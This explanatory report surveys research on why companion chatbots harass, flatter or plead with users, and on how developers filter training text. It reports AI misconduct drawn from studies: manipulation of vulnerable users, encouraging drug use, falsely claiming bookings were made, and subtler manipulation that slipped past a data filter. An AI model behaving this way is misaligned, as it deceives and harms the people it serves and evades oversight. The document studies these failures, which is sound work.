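For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi used GPT-3.5 to search 35,105 negative Google Play Store reviews of the companion app Replika. They checked the results by hand and found 800 reviews that described sexual harassment by the chatbot.

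In 177 of these reviews, the chatbot persisted after the user objected. In 85, a safety feature failed. One user had chosen "the brother option so it wouldn't hit on me", but the chatbot did anyway. The researchers reworded the reviews to protect privacy. Twenty-one of the reviewers identified themselves as minors.

Another 93 reviews described flirtation that led to a request for money. Some users received a blurred sexual photo and then an offer to subscribe. One got such an offer at the seventh message, with the explanation that the companion had missed them. A language model might write "I missed you" because it was trained on romances, but it can't add a subscription offer unless the company has built one into the app.

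The timing of the complaints also points to product decisions as a cause. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. Complaints peaked at about 3% of all reviews that December, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too, and fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023.

User feedback may also have contributed. By August 2021, Replika was running its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on feedback from users. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research suggesting that most of those users are young men, so the feedback could have taught the model to flirt with everyone. One reviewer also blamed users, writing that "people have changed this AI into a big pervert."

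Reviews can't show how common the behavior was, since most users never write one and satisfied users of the sexual features had no reason to complain. Neither study can show whether romance or companion dialogue in the training data contributed to the behavior.

### Copying text and earning reward

Suppose a developer has a set of companion dialogues in which 95% of goodbyes get a plain farewell, 4% get a plea and 1% get a cliffhanger. Training by imitation adjusts the model to maximize the average of

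log p(reply in the training text | conversation so far)

The model scores best by matching the data, so it will learn to plead about 4% of the time and use a cliffhanger about 1% of the time.

Reinforcement learning instead maximizes

average reward(model's reply, conversation so far)

If the reward is the number of messages the user sends after saying goodbye, we can use the averages from the Jessie experiment. A model that matched the dialogues would earn

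0.95 × 0.23 + 0.04 × 0.93 + 0.01 × 3.60 = 0.29

messages per goodbye. A model that always used the cliffhanger would earn 3.60, so this reward favors a tactic that made up only 1% of the text. If the model then happened to write something that worked even better, such as a cliffhanger about the user's recent breakup, training would strengthen that too, even if nobody had ever written such a line.

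The text still matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes writes. If pleading earns reward, training will strengthen it sooner in a model that already pleads now and then.

Companion logs can also pass on habits that another company's model learned from its reward signal. If Character.AI's model learned any habits from ratings or engagement, a model fine-tuned on its replies in PIPPA will pick them up too.

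The tactics in the apps are a small clue to their source. The two most common, complaining that the user is leaving too soon and pleading neglect, were the two least effective with Jessie. Training only for more messages after a goodbye should have produced more cliffhangers. The clinging replies look more like romance, and the companion that grabbed the user's arm did so between asterisks, as characters do in role-play. But this is weak evidence for imitation, because a company might reward something else, such as high ratings or whether the user returns the next day, and a different tactic could work best for that.

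Instructions, such as those in a character's description, change a model's replies without changing the model itself. If an app produces messages pleading with users to stay because an instruction tells it to keep them talking, deleting that instruction should stop the pleading immediately.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that rewarding a well-behaved assistant for approval could make it manipulative. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations over several rounds, collecting new conversations each time.

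In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful and gave it a good rating if it supported them. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging violence and drug use. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) gives the example of Pedro, a user whose methamphetamine addiction is recorded in the chatbot's memory. In another setting, a ticket-booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking.

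The researchers also tried a more realistic version of the therapy setting, in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and it gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't include such users.

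Filtering the training data sometimes made the manipulation subtler. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This avoided bad ratings and got past the filter.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies, so the study doesn't show how often real people would do so. Williams and colleagues also note that it is unclear how much of language models' sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining. Llama's pretraining data presumably included plenty of flatterers and bad friends. But the model behaved well in most settings at the start, and training on ratings was enough to change that. The researchers got similar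 results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model was flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

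This is good evidence that user ratings can cause flattery in a general assistant. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its explanation is a diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled test.

Ratings can favor flattery even when they don't come from ordinary users. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Mrinank Sharma's team, which found that human annotators, and models trained on their preferences, often preferred a flattering reply to a truthful correction.

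Some ChatGPT users want to be flattered. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts from the second half of 2025 and about 140,000 comments. Many people found ChatGPT's praise irritating, and by a rough keyword count, 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. But people who were isolated or dealing with trauma often sought affirmation and found it helpful. If these users give affirming replies a thumbs-up, a model trained on ratings may learn to affirm other users in the same way, including those who are harmed by it.

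Users' theories about the cause are less reliable. One commenter remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and blamed later versions for the flattery, but that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

### Learning from warm replies

A model can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five assistants, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on the rewritten conversations.

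The researchers then tested the models on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was about 12 points when the user expressed sadness, even without a false belief.

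The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but one trained to be warm might call coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth caused the extra errors by fine-tuning two of the assistants on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the errors didn't come from a general loss of safety training.

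The training replies were warmer but were supposed to contain the same facts, so the models learned more than tone. One possible explanation is that warm speakers in ordinary text contradict people less often, so a warm tone makes an agreeable persona more probable. Another is that the assistants had already learned some flattery from human ratings, and warmth training brought it out. Repeating the experiment with base models that had never been trained on ratings would help decide between them.

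### Giving a model a personality

Instructions can have a similar effect to warmth training. When Ibrahim and colleagues told two of the original assistants to be warm, the assistants also made more errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest increase was 14 points, in a Qwen model when users stated false beliefs. A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic just by telling it to be warm.

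Giving a model a whole character to play has a less obvious effect. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The models used a personality questionnaire to rate how agreeable each character was. They then replied in character to thousands of opinions, each followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?"

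In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. But in all nine, the average character agreed less than the same model did without a character. Llama's average score fell from 0.36 without a character to 0.05 with one, on a scale where 1 means always agreeing. A kind companion may therefore flatter people more than a grumpy one does, but less than the default assistant does.

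Some of this drop may be a scoring error. Software detected agreement partly by keywords, and a model playing a pirate may agree in words the software doesn't recognize. If the drop is real, role-play isn't the main source of these models' sycophancy, since they were more sycophantic when they weren't playing a character.

Neural steering vectors can change how strongly a model seeks relationships without new training data or instructions. The method resembles persona vectors. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a calibration study in which 297 people in the UK compared one model's replies at several strengths of relationship-seeking. They ranked the replies by how relationship-seeking the model seemed and by preference. Larger experiments recruited 1,506 people for a single exposure and 2,028 for repeated exposure.

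This method works well for measuring how relationship-seeking affects people, because researchers can vary the amount of relationship-seeking within one model. It can't show where a model's own relationship-seeking came from, but it could help predict how a reward would change it. If people like a moderate amount best, training on their approval should push a model towards that amount. Rewarding the time people spend with the model might push it further.

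### Whether companion habits reach ordinary tasks

A general assistant trained on companion dialogue might also become clingy during unrelated tasks, such as helping with a spreadsheet. Related experiments suggest that such habits can spread. Training models to be warmer in general conversations changed their answers to medical questions, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that models trained to flatter people about legal questions also flattered them about money and sport. In the study of simulated ratings, harmful behavior learned in one setting often appeared in others.

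A model can also learn habits that it shows only to certain users, as happened when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. An assistant trained on companion conversations might behave well on spreadsheet tasks but flatter users who mention being lonely, or press them to stay. Tests on ordinary tasks would therefore need to include some users who confide in the model or seem reluctant to leave.

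General assistants already have trouble with emotional subjects. Choi and colleagues sent 2,400 requests for advice about romantic relationships to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then asked, "Are you sure?" Both models accepted the user's version of events more readily in the second reply. But the automated scores used to measure this agreed poorly with human judgments, and the study doesn't show what in the models' training caused the change.

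Companies have begun to test for some of these problems. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro included early results from the research in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In those experiments, people in the US, the UK and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behavior.

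That distinction would be useful for companions too, since the tactics the apps used most were not the ones that kept people longest. Tests of a finished model can reveal clingy behavior, but finding its source requires comparing models with different training.

### Warmth without pressure

A companion can be affectionate without making it hard to leave. Jessie's plain farewell wished people "a calm and peaceful day" and didn't press them to stay. People may also become attached to a companion because it is kind and remembers what they told it, even if it never flatters them or makes them feel guilty.

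In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) show that developers can at least treat warmth and flattery as separate targets. They described each of 11 characters in roughly ten first-person statements. They had a larger model play each character, then trained three small assistants to favor its replies over their own. The assistants then generated reflections and conversations in character, which the team used as further training data.

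The characters included a sycophantic assistant that always agrees, a loving one, and one called "flourishing" that tells people hard truths for their own good. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the loving version of Llama declined and gently suggested healthier approaches.

This is encouraging, but the loving character's description also included an instruction to validate people's feelings. The tests measured which traits the models expressed, how well the characters withstood attempts to break them, and general ability. They don't show whether a loving model will correct a sad person who is wrong, and the warmth experiment is a good reason to check.

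A developer could add replies to the training data that correct a user sympathetically. For example, a user might write that her father has chest pains and that she has told him to cough. A good reply would be, "I'm so sorry, that must be frightening. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, so please call an ambulance now." Ordinary chat logs probably contain few replies like this, so making the logs warmer in tone wouldn't teach a model to combine sympathy with disagreement.

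The developer could also write better endings. Knox and colleagues worry that relationships with AI companions have no natural end, and that users feel guilty about abandoning them. They point to Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which could grow up, find a partner and leave. A companion could likewise express pleasure when its user mentions dinner plans.

### An experiment to separate the sources

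The clearest test would be to train several copies of one model, varying the dialogue and the reward independently. Starting from a base model would avoid the flattery an assistant has already learned from ratings. Half the copies would be fine-tuned on companion dialogue and half on the same amount of ordinary conversation. Within each half, one copy would get no further training, one would be rewarded for approval, and one would be rewarded for messages sent after a goodbye.

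PIPPA would be a convenient source of companion dialogue, but outsiders don't know what rewards shaped the model that generated its replies. Role-play written by people would avoid this problem. The researchers could use PIPPA for another set of copies to see whether it teaches more clinging than the human dialogue does.

Suppose the copy with neither companion dialogue nor a reward pleads after 1% of goodbyes. Companion dialogue alone raises this to 10%, a reward for messages alone raises it to 15%, and the two together raise it to 60%. The extra effect of combining them is

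60 − 10 − 15 + 1 = 36 percentage points

A result like this would mean the dialogue had made pleading much easier for the reward to strengthen. A combined rate of only 24% would mean the two effects add up. If companion dialogue made no difference with or without a reward, developers could worry less about it and more about what they reward.

The researchers would then test every copy with neutral instructions, instructions to keep the user talking, and instructions to let the user go. This would show how much of the pleading a product's maker could switch on or off without retraining. The researchers should also end some ordinary tasks with a goodbye, and search the training dialogues for any new tactics the models use. If a tactic appears only in the rewarded copies and not in the dialogues, it probably came from the reward.

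Using simulated users would make the training affordable and avoid experimenting on lonely people. But simulated users might respond to lines that real people would ignore, so the researchers would need to test the resulting replies on informed adults, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with Jessie.

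## How developers filter, label and rebalance this text

A developer who wants less fan fiction or role-play in a model can delete it, give it less weight, or label it so that the model learns when such writing is appropriate. Most documented filters weren't designed for fiction, but they can remove much of it. The quality classifier is probably the most important step for a typical mild story. By a rough estimate from published figures, one well-known classifier would keep about 3% of such stories and another about 40%.

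This section uses two invented stories about Holmes and Watson, each 5,000 words long, as an example. In "The Violin", rated General Audiences, Watson returns Holmes's violin after three years. "The Long Night", rated Explicit, is mostly sex. In this example, Common Crawl collected both before AO3 asked it to stop in December 2022. No single corpus uses every step described here, and the order varies.

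### Addresses and word lists

Developers often filter by web address first, because it takes little computation and they don't have to examine the page. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks up each page's domain in UT1, a public blocklist of websites sorted into categories, and rejects the page if the domain appears in any category. In a sample from a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, this step removed 0.26% of the text. Rules against particular words in addresses removed less than 0.1%. A similar filter removed 0.9% of the pages collected for Dolma 3, the corpus used to pretrain *Olmo 3*.

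Filters that check web addresses treat both stories alike. AO3 identifies each story by a number, so the address doesn't reveal what the story contains, and a domain list either blocks the whole archive or allows all of it. If "The Violin" were on a site devoted to erotica, a domain list that blocked the site would remove it too. Some word rules also match letters anywhere in an address, so a rule that included "sex" would remove a blog post about Holmes's retirement with "Sussex" in its address.

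Blocklists can also contain the wrong sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a corpus that marks pages as adult if their site is on a blocklist. About 3.2% of the marked French pages came from tetu.com, an LGBTQ+ site. The researchers checked 100 marked pages and found that 77 were sexually explicit, a category that included explicit fiction. Most of the other 23 came from sites that didn't belong on the list.

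C4's word list works on the text itself, and one listed word removes the whole page. If each word of a story has a one in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a story of n words survives with probability

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

A story's chance of passing the filter is 95% at 500 words, 61% at 5,000 and 0.03% at 80,000. "The Long Night" uses blocked words far more often than these figures assume, so the filter would almost certainly remove it. The filter would also remove "The Violin" if Holmes teased Watson about "the fair sex", as he does in one of the original stories. An explicit story told entirely in euphemisms could pass.

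The list was created to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues read samples of the pages it removed from C4 and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. Many discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. The list also removed an estimated 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text this way.

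Dolma 3's cleaning rules are less likely to remove a page because of a single word. One rule removes a page if at least 20% of its sentences look questionable, for example because they contain many capitalized words. Other rules remove pages that are very short, very long or repetitive. A transcript of a text adventure could fail the repetition rule if the game prints the same room description every time the player returns.

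### Classifiers for sexual content

A classifier can weigh all the words on a page instead of relying on a single word. *Mangosteen* (2025), which presents a Thai corpus, trained separate classifiers for adult content and gambling using fastText, a simple and very fast method for classifying text. People checked a random sample of the training labels.

Dolma 3's developers used fastText to sort pages into 24 topics, including adult content. In testing, 89% of the pages it labeled adult were adult, but it found only 57.5% of all adult pages. It might therefore miss "The Long Night", though these figures cover all adult pages, and fiction could be easier or harder to detect. The developers used the topics to decide how much of each to include, so they didn't automatically remove pages labeled adult.

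### How WebOrganizer sorts a story

Dolma 3's topics come from WebOrganizer, a classification tool introduced in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). It gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Creative Writing. The researchers defined each category, had a large Llama model label about 100,000 pages, and then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the small classifiers agreed with it about 93.5% of the time on topic and 91.8% on format.

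WebOrganizer's Literature topic covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while a story goes under whatever it is about. The instructions give the example of a book excerpt about a first date, which belongs in Social Life. "The Violin" would probably go there too, and "The Long Night" in Adult, but both would have the format Creative Writing. A forum role-play would probably count as a Comment Section about Games. WebOrganizer has no category for fan fiction or role-play, so it can't measure how much of either a corpus contains.

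Long stories may also end up in the wrong category. The small classifiers take in at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,300 words, so they would miss an explicit scene in the tenth chapter of a slow romance.

Wettig and colleagues used WebOrganizer to examine two quality filters. They started with 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text and kept the 30 billion that each filter scored highest. This table gives each category's share of the text:

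| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing (format) | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Comment Section (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Social Life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Games (topic) | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Adult (topic) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

### Why an educational filter removes fiction

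FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. It isn't trained to detect fiction, but a story about two men and a violin teaches little, so it will score poorly however good the prose is. A chapter in which Holmes explains how to identify tobacco ash might score higher.

Each filter kept 15% of the text overall. The fraction of a category that survived is therefore

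15% × (share after filtering ÷ share before)

For Creative Writing, this comes to about 10% with FineWeb-Edu and 43% with DCLM-fasttext. "The Violin" is also a Social Life page, and FineWeb-Edu removes most of those. If the effects of format and topic simply multiply, its chance of surviving is

15% × (1.3 ÷ 1.9) × (1.3 ÷ 4.8) ≈ 3%

with FineWeb-Edu, and about 39% with DCLM-fasttext. The multiplication is only a guess, since Wettig and colleagues don't report survival rates for stories about social life. "The Long Night" would have almost no chance with FineWeb-Edu. DCLM-fasttext kept about 18% of adult pages, slightly more than its average for all text.

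DCLM-fasttext favors pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Wettig and colleagues don't explain why it keeps so much creative writing. One possible reason is that chatbots write a lot of fluent stories, which fan fiction may resemble. Dolma 3's quality classifier was trained on similar examples and on conversations from the fiction-heavy WildChat, so it may favor stories too.

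Most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit seems to come from the kinds of page it selects. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on a random sample of pages with the same proportions of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection, and got 84% of the filter's improvement in average test scores. The same experiment with DCLM-fasttext got only 35%, so that filter's benefit depends more on which pages it picks within each category.

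The nine tests cover exam questions and commonsense reasoning but not storytelling, so a filter could make a model worse at writing fiction without lowering its scores. One small sign of harm is that the typical probability the models gave the right token in ordinary web text fell from 8.3% without a quality filter to 6.8% with FineWeb-Edu.

### Duplicates and mixing weights

Dolma 3's developers removed duplicates before sorting pages by topic and quality. Deleting exact copies reduced the corpus from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. They then removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 90 words, but kept at least one copy of each.

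Ideally, this leaves one copy of "The Violin", however many times Common Crawl collected it. But the developers searched for near-copies separately in 32 portions of the corpus. If they assigned pages to portions at random, two slightly different copies would be in the same portion only about 3% of the time. Many reposted stories may therefore remain, along with older copies of pages whose comments changed between crawls.

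Removing repeated passages can also damage a text. Several fan stories might quote the same page of Conan Doyle, and forum players often quote one another's posts in full. Deleting the quotation could leave a reply without the text it responds to.

In the last step, developers decide how much of each topic to use. Dolma 3's developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their test scores to predict the best mixture. That mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic, they discarded the 40% of text with the lowest quality scores and repeated some of the best text up to seven times.

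The developers weighted web pages by topic but not by format, so they had no separate setting for creative writing. "The Violin" would therefore be selected from among the Social Life pages, separately from physics lectures, and could appear in the training data several times or not at all.

The weights also depend on the tests a developer chooses. The mixture Wettig and colleagues found best for MMLU, a set of exam questions, contained no adult pages. The best mixture for HellaSwag, a commonsense test, raised their share of the text from 1.1% to 2.7%. Both mixtures reduced the share of creative writing. A developer who wanted a model to write good fiction would need to include a test of it.

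The companies behind the leading assistants don't disclose whether their blocklists include AO3, which quality classifiers they use, or how much weight they give to stories.

### What removing toxic text changes

Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on data with different amounts of toxic text removed. Heavier filtering made the models' writing less toxic but also made them worse at identifying toxic text. A companion chatbot that can't recognize a threat may not notice when a role-play is no longer pretend.

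A model trained on toxic text may also be easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations. They wrote more toxic text by default, but the researchers could steer them away from it more effectively. The best results came when about a tenth of the data was toxic.

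Tice and colleagues found that removing most text about AI from the training data improved their model's choices. But adding documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training also improved its choices after post-training.

The case for filtering is strongest for dangerous facts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted extensive fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

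Filtering may affect facts and habits differently, which would help reconcile these findings. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen can't easily work it out. Begging someone to stay takes much less knowledge, and a model can pick it up from ordinary novels or from one line written by a user. For habits like this, recognizing the behavior is probably more useful to a model than having read less of it. None of these experiments tested fan fiction, so this is a guess about how filtering it would work.

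### Labels instead of deletion

A developer can also keep "The Long Night" and put a label in front of it, such as "explicit fiction". During training, the model then learns to predict

p(next token | label, text so far)

A label that signals explicit content makes an explicit sentence after it more probable to the model, so training on that sentence should have less effect on the model's predictions for unlabelled text. The developer leaves the label out when the model is later used as an assistant.

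If 1% of the training text is explicit fiction and a classifier finds 57.5% of it, as Dolma 3's did for adult pages, the remaining 0.425% of the training text goes unlabelled and the model trains on it as ordinary text. Deleting what the classifier found, instead of labelling it, would leave the same amount. Labelling keeps "The Violin" in the data even if the classifier mistakes it for erotica. But the model also learns to write erotica, and a user who discovers the label could use it to request some.

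Two experiments, neither about fiction, offer some evidence that labels work. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of pretraining small models to avoid undesirable text, including deleting the worst of it. Marking each passage as good or bad, then asking the model to continue from a "good" marker, gave the best balance between good behavior and ability. Wettig and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment in which a model performed better when it was told the source of each page during pretraining.

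AO3's headers are a convenient source of labels, but a text extractor may delete them, and a rating is hard to recover from the story alone. In *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, Qiao and Pope (2022) trained several classifiers to predict AO3's ratings from passages of five or ten sentences. The best scored 0.395, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy reached nearly 70% when the classifiers only had to separate General Audiences from all other ratings.

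Part of the problem is that each passage had the rating of its whole story, so ten sentences from an explicit novel would be labeled explicit even if they only described breakfast. Scores improved with longer passages, which fits this explanation.

Qiao and Pope also suspect that many writers chose the wrong rating. They read 20 stories from the General Audiences category and considered 15 unsuitable for it. But they objected to subjects such as illness, death and dating, as well as to profanity. AO3's writers may disagree with them about what a general audience can read, and a better classifier wouldn't settle that.

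The violence classifiers that Wolska and colleagues trained did better but would still produce many false alarms. In one of the harder tests, a fifth of the stories carried AO3's violence warning. The best classifier found 77% of these, and 62% of the stories it flagged had the warning. Only about 7% of works in the whole archive carry it, so at the same error rates, about two-thirds of the stories flagged there would have no violence warning. Some of those would still be violent, because AO3 lets writers decline to warn.

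A simple method that counted words across each whole story usually beat BERT, which could process only 512 tokens per story. Both studies are from 2022, and a current language model that can process a whole novel would probably do better. It could also label individual scenes, which AO3's headers don't do.

### Screening chat logs

Chat logs need further screening because one speaker is a real person. A developer may want to remove sexual content, anything involving children, and personal details.

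Classifiers miss a lot of sexual chat. A developer who filtered WildChat with the language model that Gupta and colleagues used would leave nearly a third of the explicit conversations in the data. But removing all of them would also remove examples that a model needs to learn how to respect limits, because in some of these conversations a user sets a limit or a model declines to continue.

Screening for children means looking for both child characters and child users. OpenAI's moderation tool has a category for sexual content involving minors, but a scene may never mention anyone's age. A user might mention homework thirty messages before the conversation turns romantic, and a tool that checks messages one at a time wouldn't connect the two. Checking the whole conversation would catch more of these cases, though it would also remove some conversations with adult students.

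Personal details are hard to separate from invented ones. If someone types, "I'm Anna, and I live above the bakery", she may be describing herself or her character. WildChat used software to find and remove personal information. Software that removed every name would also remove the names of fictional characters, such as Holmes and Watson.

Dolma 3's developers documented a more careful method, though they used it on PDFs. One language model checked each document for sensitive personal information, and another identified its type. The developers then applied rules based on whether that type of document was meant for the public. These rules allowed research papers to include their authors' names and employers but excluded bank statements. They would also exclude a private companion chat, even if it contained no names. The process removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

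Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose much less about how they screen role-play for fine-tuning, so outsiders can't tell whether the fine-tuning data contained no sexual role-play, showed characters going along with it, or showed them refusing.
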